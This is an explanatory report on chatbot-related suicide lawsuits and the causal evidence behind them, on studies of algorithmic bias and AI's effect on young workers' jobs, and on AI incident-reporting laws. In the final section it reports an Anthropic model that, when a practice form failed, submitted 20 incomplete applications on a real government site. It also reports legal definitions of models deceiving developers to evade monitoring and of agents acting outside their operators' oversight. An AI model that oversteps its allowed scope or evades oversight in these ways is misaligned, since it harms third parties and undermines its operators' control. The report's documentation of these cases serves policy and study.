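OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company says that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", Adam's misuse of the product was to blame. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company also says Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, that people he trusted had ignored his requests for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made his depression worse. OpenAI adds that its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

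The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said that Adam had used the chatbot the way OpenAI programmed it to act. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and by December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Outsiders can check either side's selection only if the court makes enough of the record public.

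### What the log can show

The complaint includes counts taken from the conversations and from OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of self-harm.

| What the family's lawyers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Mentions of suicide by Adam | 213 |
| Mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's replies | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
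| Flagged with more than 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |

These counts show that the software could detect a worsening crisis, but each has to be interpreted carefully. The 1,275 mentions of suicide include some of the help that OpenAI points to, because a reply recommending a helpline also mentions suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the family says the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. The number of alarming messages depends on the cut-off, with 23 at 90 per cent and 377 at the loosest setting. Even the loosest setting would have missed a photograph that Adam uploaded on the day he died, because the software scored it at 0 per cent.

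The log is good evidence of what Adam wrote, what the chatbot replied and what OpenAI's software could have detected. If the court accepts the family's version, the log can also show that particular replies broke any reasonable standard of care. But proving that the chatbot caused the death requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and the log records only what happened.

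Several accounts of Adam's last months fit a chat log in which messages about suicide became more frequent. The chatbot may have turned passing thoughts into a plan, or it may have been where he described a crisis that was already under way. It could also have delayed his death for a time and then contributed to it. OpenAI could replay Adam's messages to GPT-4o or a newer model and compare the replies, but this would not show what would have happened to him without those conversations.

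A chatbot's effect is easier to judge when a user writes that they want someone to stop them, because there is an obvious alternative reply, and it might have brought a parent into the room. Suicidal crises often pass. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden reported on 515 people whom others had physically stopped from taking their lives. An average of more than 26 years later, about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. This makes it plausible that a different reply can save a life, but it does not prove that one would have saved Adam's.

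In California, a jury in a case like this generally decides whether a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, even if there were other causes. A jury could therefore accept everything OpenAI says about Adam's history and still find the company liable.

A clean medical history would not settle the cause either, as another family's case shows. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026, 23 days after he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation named long philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor. OpenAI would find it harder to attribute his death to an earlier illness. But when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied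 suicides in 27 states, 54 per cent of those who died had no known mental health condition, so the lack of a diagnosis cannot by itself show that the chatbot was the cause.

### The Character.AI case ended without an answer

Character.AI's users talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the company had built a dangerous product and failed to warn families. The company argued, among other things, that the US constitution's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output.

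In May 2025 a federal judge rejected that argument, at least at that early stage, and let the claims about defective design and missing warnings proceed, according to Mondaq, a legal publisher. George Mason University's Center for Assurance Research and Engineering (2026) concludes from the case that the law may treat such a chatbot as a product. In late 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats. The parties then settled before the court reached the merits, Mondaq reports, so nobody publicly tested the evidence on causation. A crash investigation, by contrast, continues until the board publishes a finding, even if the airline pays every family in the meantime.

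### Where the lawsuits stand

Raine v. OpenAI has not reached trial, and Mondaq describes its questions of duty, defect and causation as unresolved. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court grouped it with 11 other California cases about ChatGPT (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused most of the work on all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. In the latest reported step, on 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

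The number of suits has grown quickly. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 in early September, but 30 of them were new filings about a single school shooting in Canada. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states used the same outside lawyers and large identical passages. The eight complaints therefore provide much less evidence than eight independent ones would. The number of lawsuits, like the number of entries in the AI incident databases, depends on how people divide up events.

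Oregon followed on 17 November with a lawsuit seeking at least $2 billion. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), the state cites tests by the non-profit Common Sense Media of ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18. Given more than 200 test prompts that called for a crisis response, the chatbot offered no helpline, professional or other resource a quarter of the time. With about 200 prompts, chance could move that share by about six percentage points either way. The tests measured the chatbot's replies to testers, which a developer can improve and retest without first establishing what caused any deaths.

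### Why the totals would not show it

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 per 100,000. Suppose that 1.2 billion people use chatbots every week and die by suicide at that rate. The expected number of deaths among them is

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year,

even if chatbots have no effect at all. If chatbots raised or lowered the rate by 1 per cent, there would be about 1,080 more or fewer deaths each year. ICAO counted 296 deaths on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, and in most years the total is below 1,080. Yet 1,080 is only about 0.15 per cent of the world's suicides.

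Such an effect would be hard to see mainly because suicide rates already change for other reasons. The world's rate fell by about 35 per cent between 2000 and 2021, or roughly 2 per cent a year, for reasons unrelated to chatbots. An effect of 1 per cent would be half the size of one ordinary year's change. Many countries also record suicides poorly, so the world total is itself an estimate. Random variation is a smaller problem. With 108,000 expected deaths, it would typically move the yearly total by about 330, so a change of 1,080 would stand out if everything else stayed the same.

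The assumptions are rough. In a filing attached to the San Francisco order, the plaintiffs' lawyers cite OpenAI's claim of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, up more than 200 million since March. That makes 1.2 billion for late 2026 plausible, but it is still an assumption. Chatbot users are also unlikely to be typical of the world's population. If their suicide rate were 7 per 100,000, the expected total would be 84,000, and at 12 per 100,000 it would be 144,000. A uniform 1 per cent change is also a simplification, because chatbots may endanger a few vulnerable people while helping others, and the two effects could partly cancel out.

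The same arithmetic shows how often suicide and recent chatbot use will coincide. According to the lawyers' filing, OpenAI has 67.7 million weekly users in the United States. At the national rate of roughly 14 suicides per 100,000 people, about 9,500 of them would die by suicide each year, or about 180 a week, even if ChatGPT played no part. Finding the app on the phone of someone who has died is therefore weak evidence that it contributed to the death. The families' evidence is stronger because it concerns what the chatbot wrote.

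### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

OpenAI's October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users Altman had announced that month. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent seemed unusually attached to the chatbot emotionally.

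OpenAI worked with clinicians to write detailed descriptions of such conversations, then used automated tools to look for matches in real traffic. It warned that the figures were early estimates and that small differences in measurement could change them a lot because these conversations are so rare. Wrongly flagging one ordinary user in 2,000 would add 400,000 people to the 1.2 million. Clinicians who reviewed the replies agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

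Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, criticised the company in the *New York Times* for publishing the figures without comparable ones from earlier months. Without those, nobody outside the company could tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking. OpenAI did compare the new version of GPT-5 with the previous one, on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated graders judged that the new version behaved as intended 91 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for the previous one. OpenAI had therefore tested its repair, but it also set the standard, chose the conversations and ran the graders.

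The figure of 1.2 million people a week does not mean that ChatGPT put them in danger. In a US government survey for 2023, about 5 per cent of adults said they had seriously considered suicide during the year, and 1.4 per cent had made a plan. Many such people will write about it to a chatbot if they use one. Most of the people the software flags will not die by suicide. At the world rate, about 1,400 of 800 million users would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all of them had shown explicit signs that week, there would be more than 800 flagged users for each death. A developer that alerted families or the police every time would therefore report many people who were not about to die, and some users might stop confiding in anyone.

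### What the studies have found

Most research on chatbots and suicide tests the chatbots' answers. In a study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and his colleagues had 13 clinicians rate 30 questions about suicide by risk. They put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, giving 9,000 replies. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions and never directly answered the very high-risk ones, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers did not test conversations with several turns, and OpenAI says its safeguards weaken in long conversations. Also in August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that researchers posing as 13-year-olds had received harmful content in more than half of 1,200 replies. The report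 had not been peer reviewed.

Chatbots can also help people who are unwell. In a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College gave 106 adults Therabot, a chatbot they had built for therapy, and kept 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. This is good evidence that a purpose-built chatbot can relieve depression for a few weeks, at least compared with waiting. But the researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal, and staff watched the conversations and stepped in when they saw a safety concern. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how an unsupervised general chatbot would affect someone in crisis.

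Evidence of benefit for suicidal people is weaker. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide or thinking about it. Their accounts deserve as much weight as the families' accounts of harm, but the survey may have missed people who stopped using the app because they found it harmful, and it could not include anyone who had died.

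Research on everyday use has produced mixed results. In a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people in 2025, participants who chose to use ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 US adults and reported in early 2026 that people who used generative AI daily were about 30 per cent more likely to report at least moderate depression. Here too, the depression may have led to the use.

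Danish psychiatrists searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use had worsened their condition, in some cases with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Other patients seemed to benefit. Clinicians record chatbot use only when it comes up, so 38 is probably an undercount. In each case, the illness could have led to the chatbot use. None of these studies measured whether chatbots change the number of people who die.

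### Studies that could establish an effect

A randomised trial is the best way to separate the effect of a chatbot from the distress that leads people to it. Deaths are so rare, however, that the trial would have to be enormous. For the usual standards of a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

*n* ≈ 16 ÷ (*p* × *r*²)

people, where *p* is the yearly death rate and *r* is the proportional change to detect. With *p* at 9 per 100,000, detecting a 10 per cent change takes about 18 million people in each group for a year. Detecting a 1 per cent change takes about 1.8 billion, more people than the 1.2 billion assumed above.

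A trial among users at high risk would be more practical. If users flagged by the software die by suicide at 50 times the average rate, about 360,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a 10 per cent change, and OpenAI's software flags more than that every week. Researchers could also measure suicide attempts, which are far more common than deaths. It would be unethical to give anyone a reply that doctors believe is dangerous. But Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Altman has acknowledged that experts are unsure how a chatbot should best handle such conversations. Where experts are unsure, a developer could randomly assign users to one of two responses that clinicians consider safe, such as offering a crisis line number (988 in the United States, by call or text) or offering to connect the user directly.

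Other designs use events that have already happened.

| Design | What researchers would compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Users assigned by chance to different crisis responses | Shows which response is better, but not the effect of having a chatbot at all |
| Staggered change | Groups that got a new model or rule at different times | Other changes may have happened at the same time |
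| Matched comparison | Chats of users who died and of similar users who did not | Distress can cause both the chats and the death |
| Within-person comparison | A person's last weeks and the same person's earlier weeks | A crisis usually deepens before a death, with or without a chatbot |

The second design would suit the rule changes of May 2024 and February 2025. If OpenAI introduced a change to some users before others, researchers could check whether self-harm rose earlier in the first group. A change that reached everyone on the same day would allow a weaker test, because researchers could only compare the periods before and after it.

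All of these designs need two kinds of record, held by different organisations. OpenAI and its competitors have the conversations and know who received which model and when. Government statistical offices have the death certificates, while hospitals and health services have records of suicide attempts. Linking these records requires identifying people in some of the most sensitive data that exist, so approved researchers would have to work in a secure setting where they can analyse the conversations but cannot take them away. Denmark already links national health and death registers in this way, but those registers contain no chatbot logs.

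Giacomazzo reports that Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter died in February 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, has asked OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. Those conversations could show how the chatbot responds as a crisis worsens and how often it misses an obvious plea for help. To learn whether the chatbot affects who dies, researchers would also need the conversations of people who went through similar crises and survived.

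## Harms that show only in totals: a health-care algorithm and young workers' jobs

To learn whether chatbots affect suicide, researchers would have to compare people who died with similar people who survived. In 2019 US researchers made a similar comparison in health care and found a harm that no single patient's record could have shown. Economists are now comparing groups of workers to find out whether AI is reducing young people's employment, but they disagree about the cause.

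### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. They use software to choose which patients get this help because places are limited. One such product scores 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the 2019 study.

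Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined that product at a large teaching hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score based on past insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put patients with scores in the top 3 per cent forward for the programme, and asked doctors to consider others with fairly high scores.

The developer had designed the software to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. Sicker people usually require more treatment, so cost partly reflects need, but it understates the needs of Black patients. Hospitals and insurers spend less on them than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. In this study, the difference was about $1,800 a year. The software learned this pattern accurately, so it gave Black patients lower scores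 than equally sick White patients.

Patients could not have noticed, because they did not know how the software scored anyone else. A doctor might have thought a particular score was too low, but any scoring system makes some mistakes, and one doctor sees too few patients to spot a pattern. The developer's own tests could have missed it too, because the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Incident databases built on news reports had no event to record.

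The researchers found the bias because the hospital gave them both the scores and the patients' medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients who attended the hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that the Black patients' illnesses were less well controlled.

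Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They simulated the correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it. They measured need by the number of chronic conditions, counting only diagnosed ones, so if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true disparity is larger.

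### Changing the target

The researchers then trained new versions of the software on the same hospital's data, changing only what it predicted.

| What the software predicted | Black share of the highest-scoring patients |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share. The developer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the developer used a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84 per cent. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the new target included the kind of measure used to judge the result. The researchers found and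 measured a failure, traced it to a design decision and tested a fix, without having to show that it had killed any particular patient.

It is harder to tell how far other tools have changed. New York's regulators wrote to the developer's parent company, UnitedHealth, within days of publication. In 2022 California's attorney general asked hospitals to list the decision-making software they used. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule forbidding health-care providers that receive federal money to discriminate through such tools. The rule also requires them to look for tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce any risk of discrimination from using them. The software in the 2019 study did not use race, so this duty would have covered it only because it used age and sex. Checking its inputs alone would not have revealed the bias, which came from the outcome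 it was built to predict.

Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 65 per cent of US hospitals used predictive models, and that 44 per cent of those had tested them for bias on their own patients. No public register lists what each model predicts, so it is hard to know how many still rank patients by cost.

### The missing jobs

NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a 21-year-old engineering graduate who had sent about 450 applications and had about 19 interviews but no offers. She could not know whether AI had reduced the number of jobs, and each employer that rejected her knew little beyond its own hiring. If AI is responsible, the evidence will be in how many young people were hired across thousands of employers.

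The best-known attempt to count them is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), updated in August. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work a language model could help with or do. The table shows how employment changed between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

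| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | About −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | About +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | About +10% |
| All ages, most exposed group | About +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | About +6% |

The headline figure comes from the first two rows. Had young workers' employment in exposed jobs kept pace with that of their less exposed peers, it would have reached 110 per cent of its starting level. It actually fell to 89 per cent, so the gap is

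1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19, or 19 per cent.

By the same measure, the gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. It is barely visible in total employment because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

Comparing young workers in exposed jobs with less exposed young workers helps to rule out causes that affect all young people equally. Comparing them with older workers in exposed jobs helps to rule out a slump in the whole occupation, which would have hurt older workers too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap came from reduced hiring, not from more young workers losing or leaving their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them. This pattern is consistent with AI having caused the gap, but the researchers do not claim to have shown that it did.

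The researchers report weaknesses in their own evidence. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from about 18 to 9 points. Something else may have hurt educated young workers, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic. Of the roughly 30-point decline since mid-2020, the researchers estimate that 13 points reversed that boom and 17 were a fall below the pre-pandemic level.

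The third weakness is that a large government survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services but not for education, health and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference. The national effect could be much smaller than 19 per cent.

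### Remote work fits the same dates

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers have mistaken the effects of remote work for the effects of AI. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so firms may prefer experienced staff. They used 243 million records of new hires, mostly from online CVs, and 407 million job adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and by how often adverts in 2021 and 2022 offered remote work. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

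When the economists analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each was associated with a fall in the junior share of new hires by 2025. The fall was roughly 4 to 5 percentage points larger in occupations with far above average exposure than in those with average exposure. When the economists included both kinds of exposure in one analysis, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect mostly disappeared.

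A simple model shows why such similar occupations make the two hard to separate. Let *a* be the true effect of AI exposure, *r* the true effect of remote work and *ρ* the correlation between them, with both exposures on the same scale. An analysis that includes only one exposure then measures

AI alone = *a* + *ρr*

remote work alone = *r* + *ρa*.

The table solves these equations with *ρ* = 0.77 for three invented pairs of results, all within the reported range.

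| Measured with AI alone | Measured with remote work alone | True effect of AI | True effect of remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 points | −5.0 points | −0.4 | −4.7 |
| −4.5 points | −4.5 points | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| −5.0 points | −4.0 points | −4.7 | −0.4 |

A one-point difference in each measurement shifts nearly all the blame from remote work to AI. With so many records, chance is unlikely to cause an error of that size, but a poor measure of exposure could. Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulations and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result. However, their remote-work measure records what employers offered, while their AI measure predicts which tasks AI could speed up. They had no equally large dataset on which firms actually use AI.

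The two teams also get different results when they include both explanations. Accounting for remote work shrank the ADP gap between the most and least exposed young workers only from about 18 to 15 points. When the Stanford researchers followed the other team's method as closely as they could on their own data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The difference may come from the data, or from how each team defines a junior worker. ADP records age, while the company that supplied the CV data infers seniority from job titles and work history.

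The timing of the fall in junior hiring doesn't settle whether AI caused it, either. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in the economist David Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, dates the fall to early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Deming takes this date from a chart by Lambert and Schindler, who put the downward break in late 2022. Either date is early for AI, since few firms could have reorganised their hiring around ChatGPT within weeks of its release. But the gap in the ADP data kept widening until mid-2026, long after the main shift to remote work, and that is easier to explain if AI played a growing part.

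Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, blame the fall in young workers' jobs on the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022. The ADP estimate barely changed when adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, but that measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and may not suit office jobs well. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) adds disrupted schooling during the pandemic as a possible cause, and notes that several explanations may be partly true.

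### Choosing whom to compare

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on unemployment. They reasoned that summer 2026 might be the first in which enough firms used AI to affect new graduates. Using a monthly government survey, they compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with the same age group in earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike or rise significantly relative to either of the other two groups. Counting people who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They did find some link with remote work.

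This result is compatible with the ADP gap, because a graduate who takes a restaurant job after failing to become an analyst is not unemployed. In the ADP sample, about 57 per cent of young workers were in the more exposed occupations in November 2022. An 11 per cent fall in employment in those occupations and a 10 per cent rise in the others leave young people's total employment only about 2 per cent lower.

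The comparison with young people without degrees could also hide an effect. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that the decline in exposed occupations was among young workers without a degree. The ADP data also show a clearer gap in occupations that employ few graduates, such as clerical work. If AI is hurting young people with and without degrees, comparing the two groups would understate the damage. The Economic Policy Institute argues in *Class of 2026* that AI is probably not the cause because unemployment has risen for both groups, but AI could be raising unemployment in both.

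European studies also reach different answers depending on what they count. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes two of them. Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI had fallen from about 279,000 to 239,000, or 14 per cent, since 2022. Its researchers warn that demographic change and longer education may have contributed. Eurofound, an EU agency, studied hiring of people aged 15 to 29 across the EU and sorted jobs by how much workers actually use AI. Between 2022 and 2025 the hiring rate fell from 17.9 to 15.9 per cent for young people and from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent for those aged 30 to 49. The fall was proportionally slightly larger for the older group, so Eurofound found no special harm to the young.

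In France, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28.3 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to a study that Bertheau co-wrote and describes in *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (2026). This resembles the American pattern, but the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of AI from that of remote work.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

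The most informative occupations are those exposed to AI but not easily done remotely, or the reverse. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are exposed to AI but mostly work on site, while family therapists can often work remotely and are less exposed. The ADP researchers found that young workers did worse in more exposed occupations even among those that can't be done from home. If the same held in the CV data, remote work could not be the whole explanation.

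Records of which firms use AI, and when they started, would help more. Researchers could then compare firms that adopted AI but kept staff in the office with firms that went remote without adopting AI. This comparison would not be decisive, because a firm's struggles might lead it both to buy AI tools and to stop hiring. A large employer could avoid this problem by introducing the tools in randomly chosen departments first and tracking how many beginners each department hires.

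The hospital study was easier to resolve because its researchers could examine and alter the suspected cause.

| | Hospital software | Young workers' jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | Diagnoses and test results for each patient | Employment by age and occupation |
| Comparison group | White patients with the same score | Less exposed young workers, or older workers in the same jobs |
| Measure of the suspected cause | The score itself, with a known target | An estimate of what AI could do in each job |
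| Test of a change | Retrain the software to predict illness | Nobody can rerun 2022 to 2026 without AI |
| Outside check | The developer repeated the analysis on its own patients | Other teams use different data and get different answers |

ADP's agreement bars the Stanford team from publishing the payroll records, although anyone can download monthly results by occupation. ADP also hides each firm's identity from the team, so the researchers cannot add information on which firms use AI. If a trusted statistical office held the payroll records, the CV data and a survey of AI use, both teams could run both analyses on all the data, which would serve the same purpose as raising a Comet from the sea bed.

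### The cost of waiting

The patients in the hospital study received their scores between 2013 and 2015, and the findings came out in October 2019. By then, patients wrongly passed over could have gone without the extra care for nearly four years or longer, and nobody could say which patients would have received it under a better score.

Young workers who start their careers when jobs are scarce may earn less for years. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found that Canadians who graduated into a typical recession earned about 9 per cent less at first, and that the loss took around ten years to fade. A shortage of entry-level jobs caused by AI could last longer than a recession. Employers would also have fewer experienced staff later, because they would have hired fewer beginners.

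The explanation matters for policy. Lambert and Schindler think remote work is the easier problem to manage, since firms can bring beginners into the office more often and train their managers. They think AI would call for more drastic remedies. Some measures, such as paying firms to train beginners, make sense under either explanation. Governments could begin these now, just as engineers changed the 737's procedures before they agreed on why the rudder had moved. If governments wait for proof, help may come too late for the people in the data. Someone who was 22 when OpenAI released ChatGPT will be 26 by the end of 2026, and no longer in the age group that economists are debating.

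## Reporting AI incidents and near misses before a catastrophe

A government can respond late to a shortage of entry-level jobs and still help the next group of graduates. A late response to an AI failure that killed thousands of people would do far less good, so lawmakers and companies are trying to collect reports of smaller failures first. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was an early and awkward test of their reporting rules.

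### What the laws require

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The company that supplies one must report any serious incident, meaning a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. They point out that the definition mainly covers harm that has already happened, so it leaves out near misses. The supplier investigates its own incident, and national regulators decide whether to act. As of July 2026, none of these duties applied.

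Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the developer learns its model was involved. The developer must then send updates and a final report that explains the cause. EU whistleblower law protects staff who report violations of the act, but the company gets no immunity for reporting.

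California's law, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
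- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to draw out such deception do not count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed.

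The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The office must review the report, but the law does not require it to investigate. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that fails to comply (California Governor's Office, 2025).

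Outsiders will learn little from these reports because the law exempts them from public records requests (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Officials can share the reports with legislators and the governor, though possibly with trade secrets blacked out (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary that does not name companies.

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer who maintains servers and sees agents misbehaving might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but an agent's misbehaviour may not break any law.

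New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues report that its final version adopts California's definition, whereas an earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to an office that the state is creating in its Department of Financial Services. New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public safety. Reports will arrive sooner than under California's longer deadline, but New York's definition will exclude the same failures.

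### Voluntary schemes and a proposed board

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

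This definition covers events that hurt nobody and involve no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and over the summer it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. None of California's four categories covers that event.

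The practices call for developers to keep time-stamped logs that agents cannot alter, cross-check important facts with models from a different family, and tell the owners of any system an agent compromised. Developers can then report incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. Reporting is voluntary, with no fixed deadline and no legal protection for a company that reports. The developer investigates, though the document recommends outside auditors.

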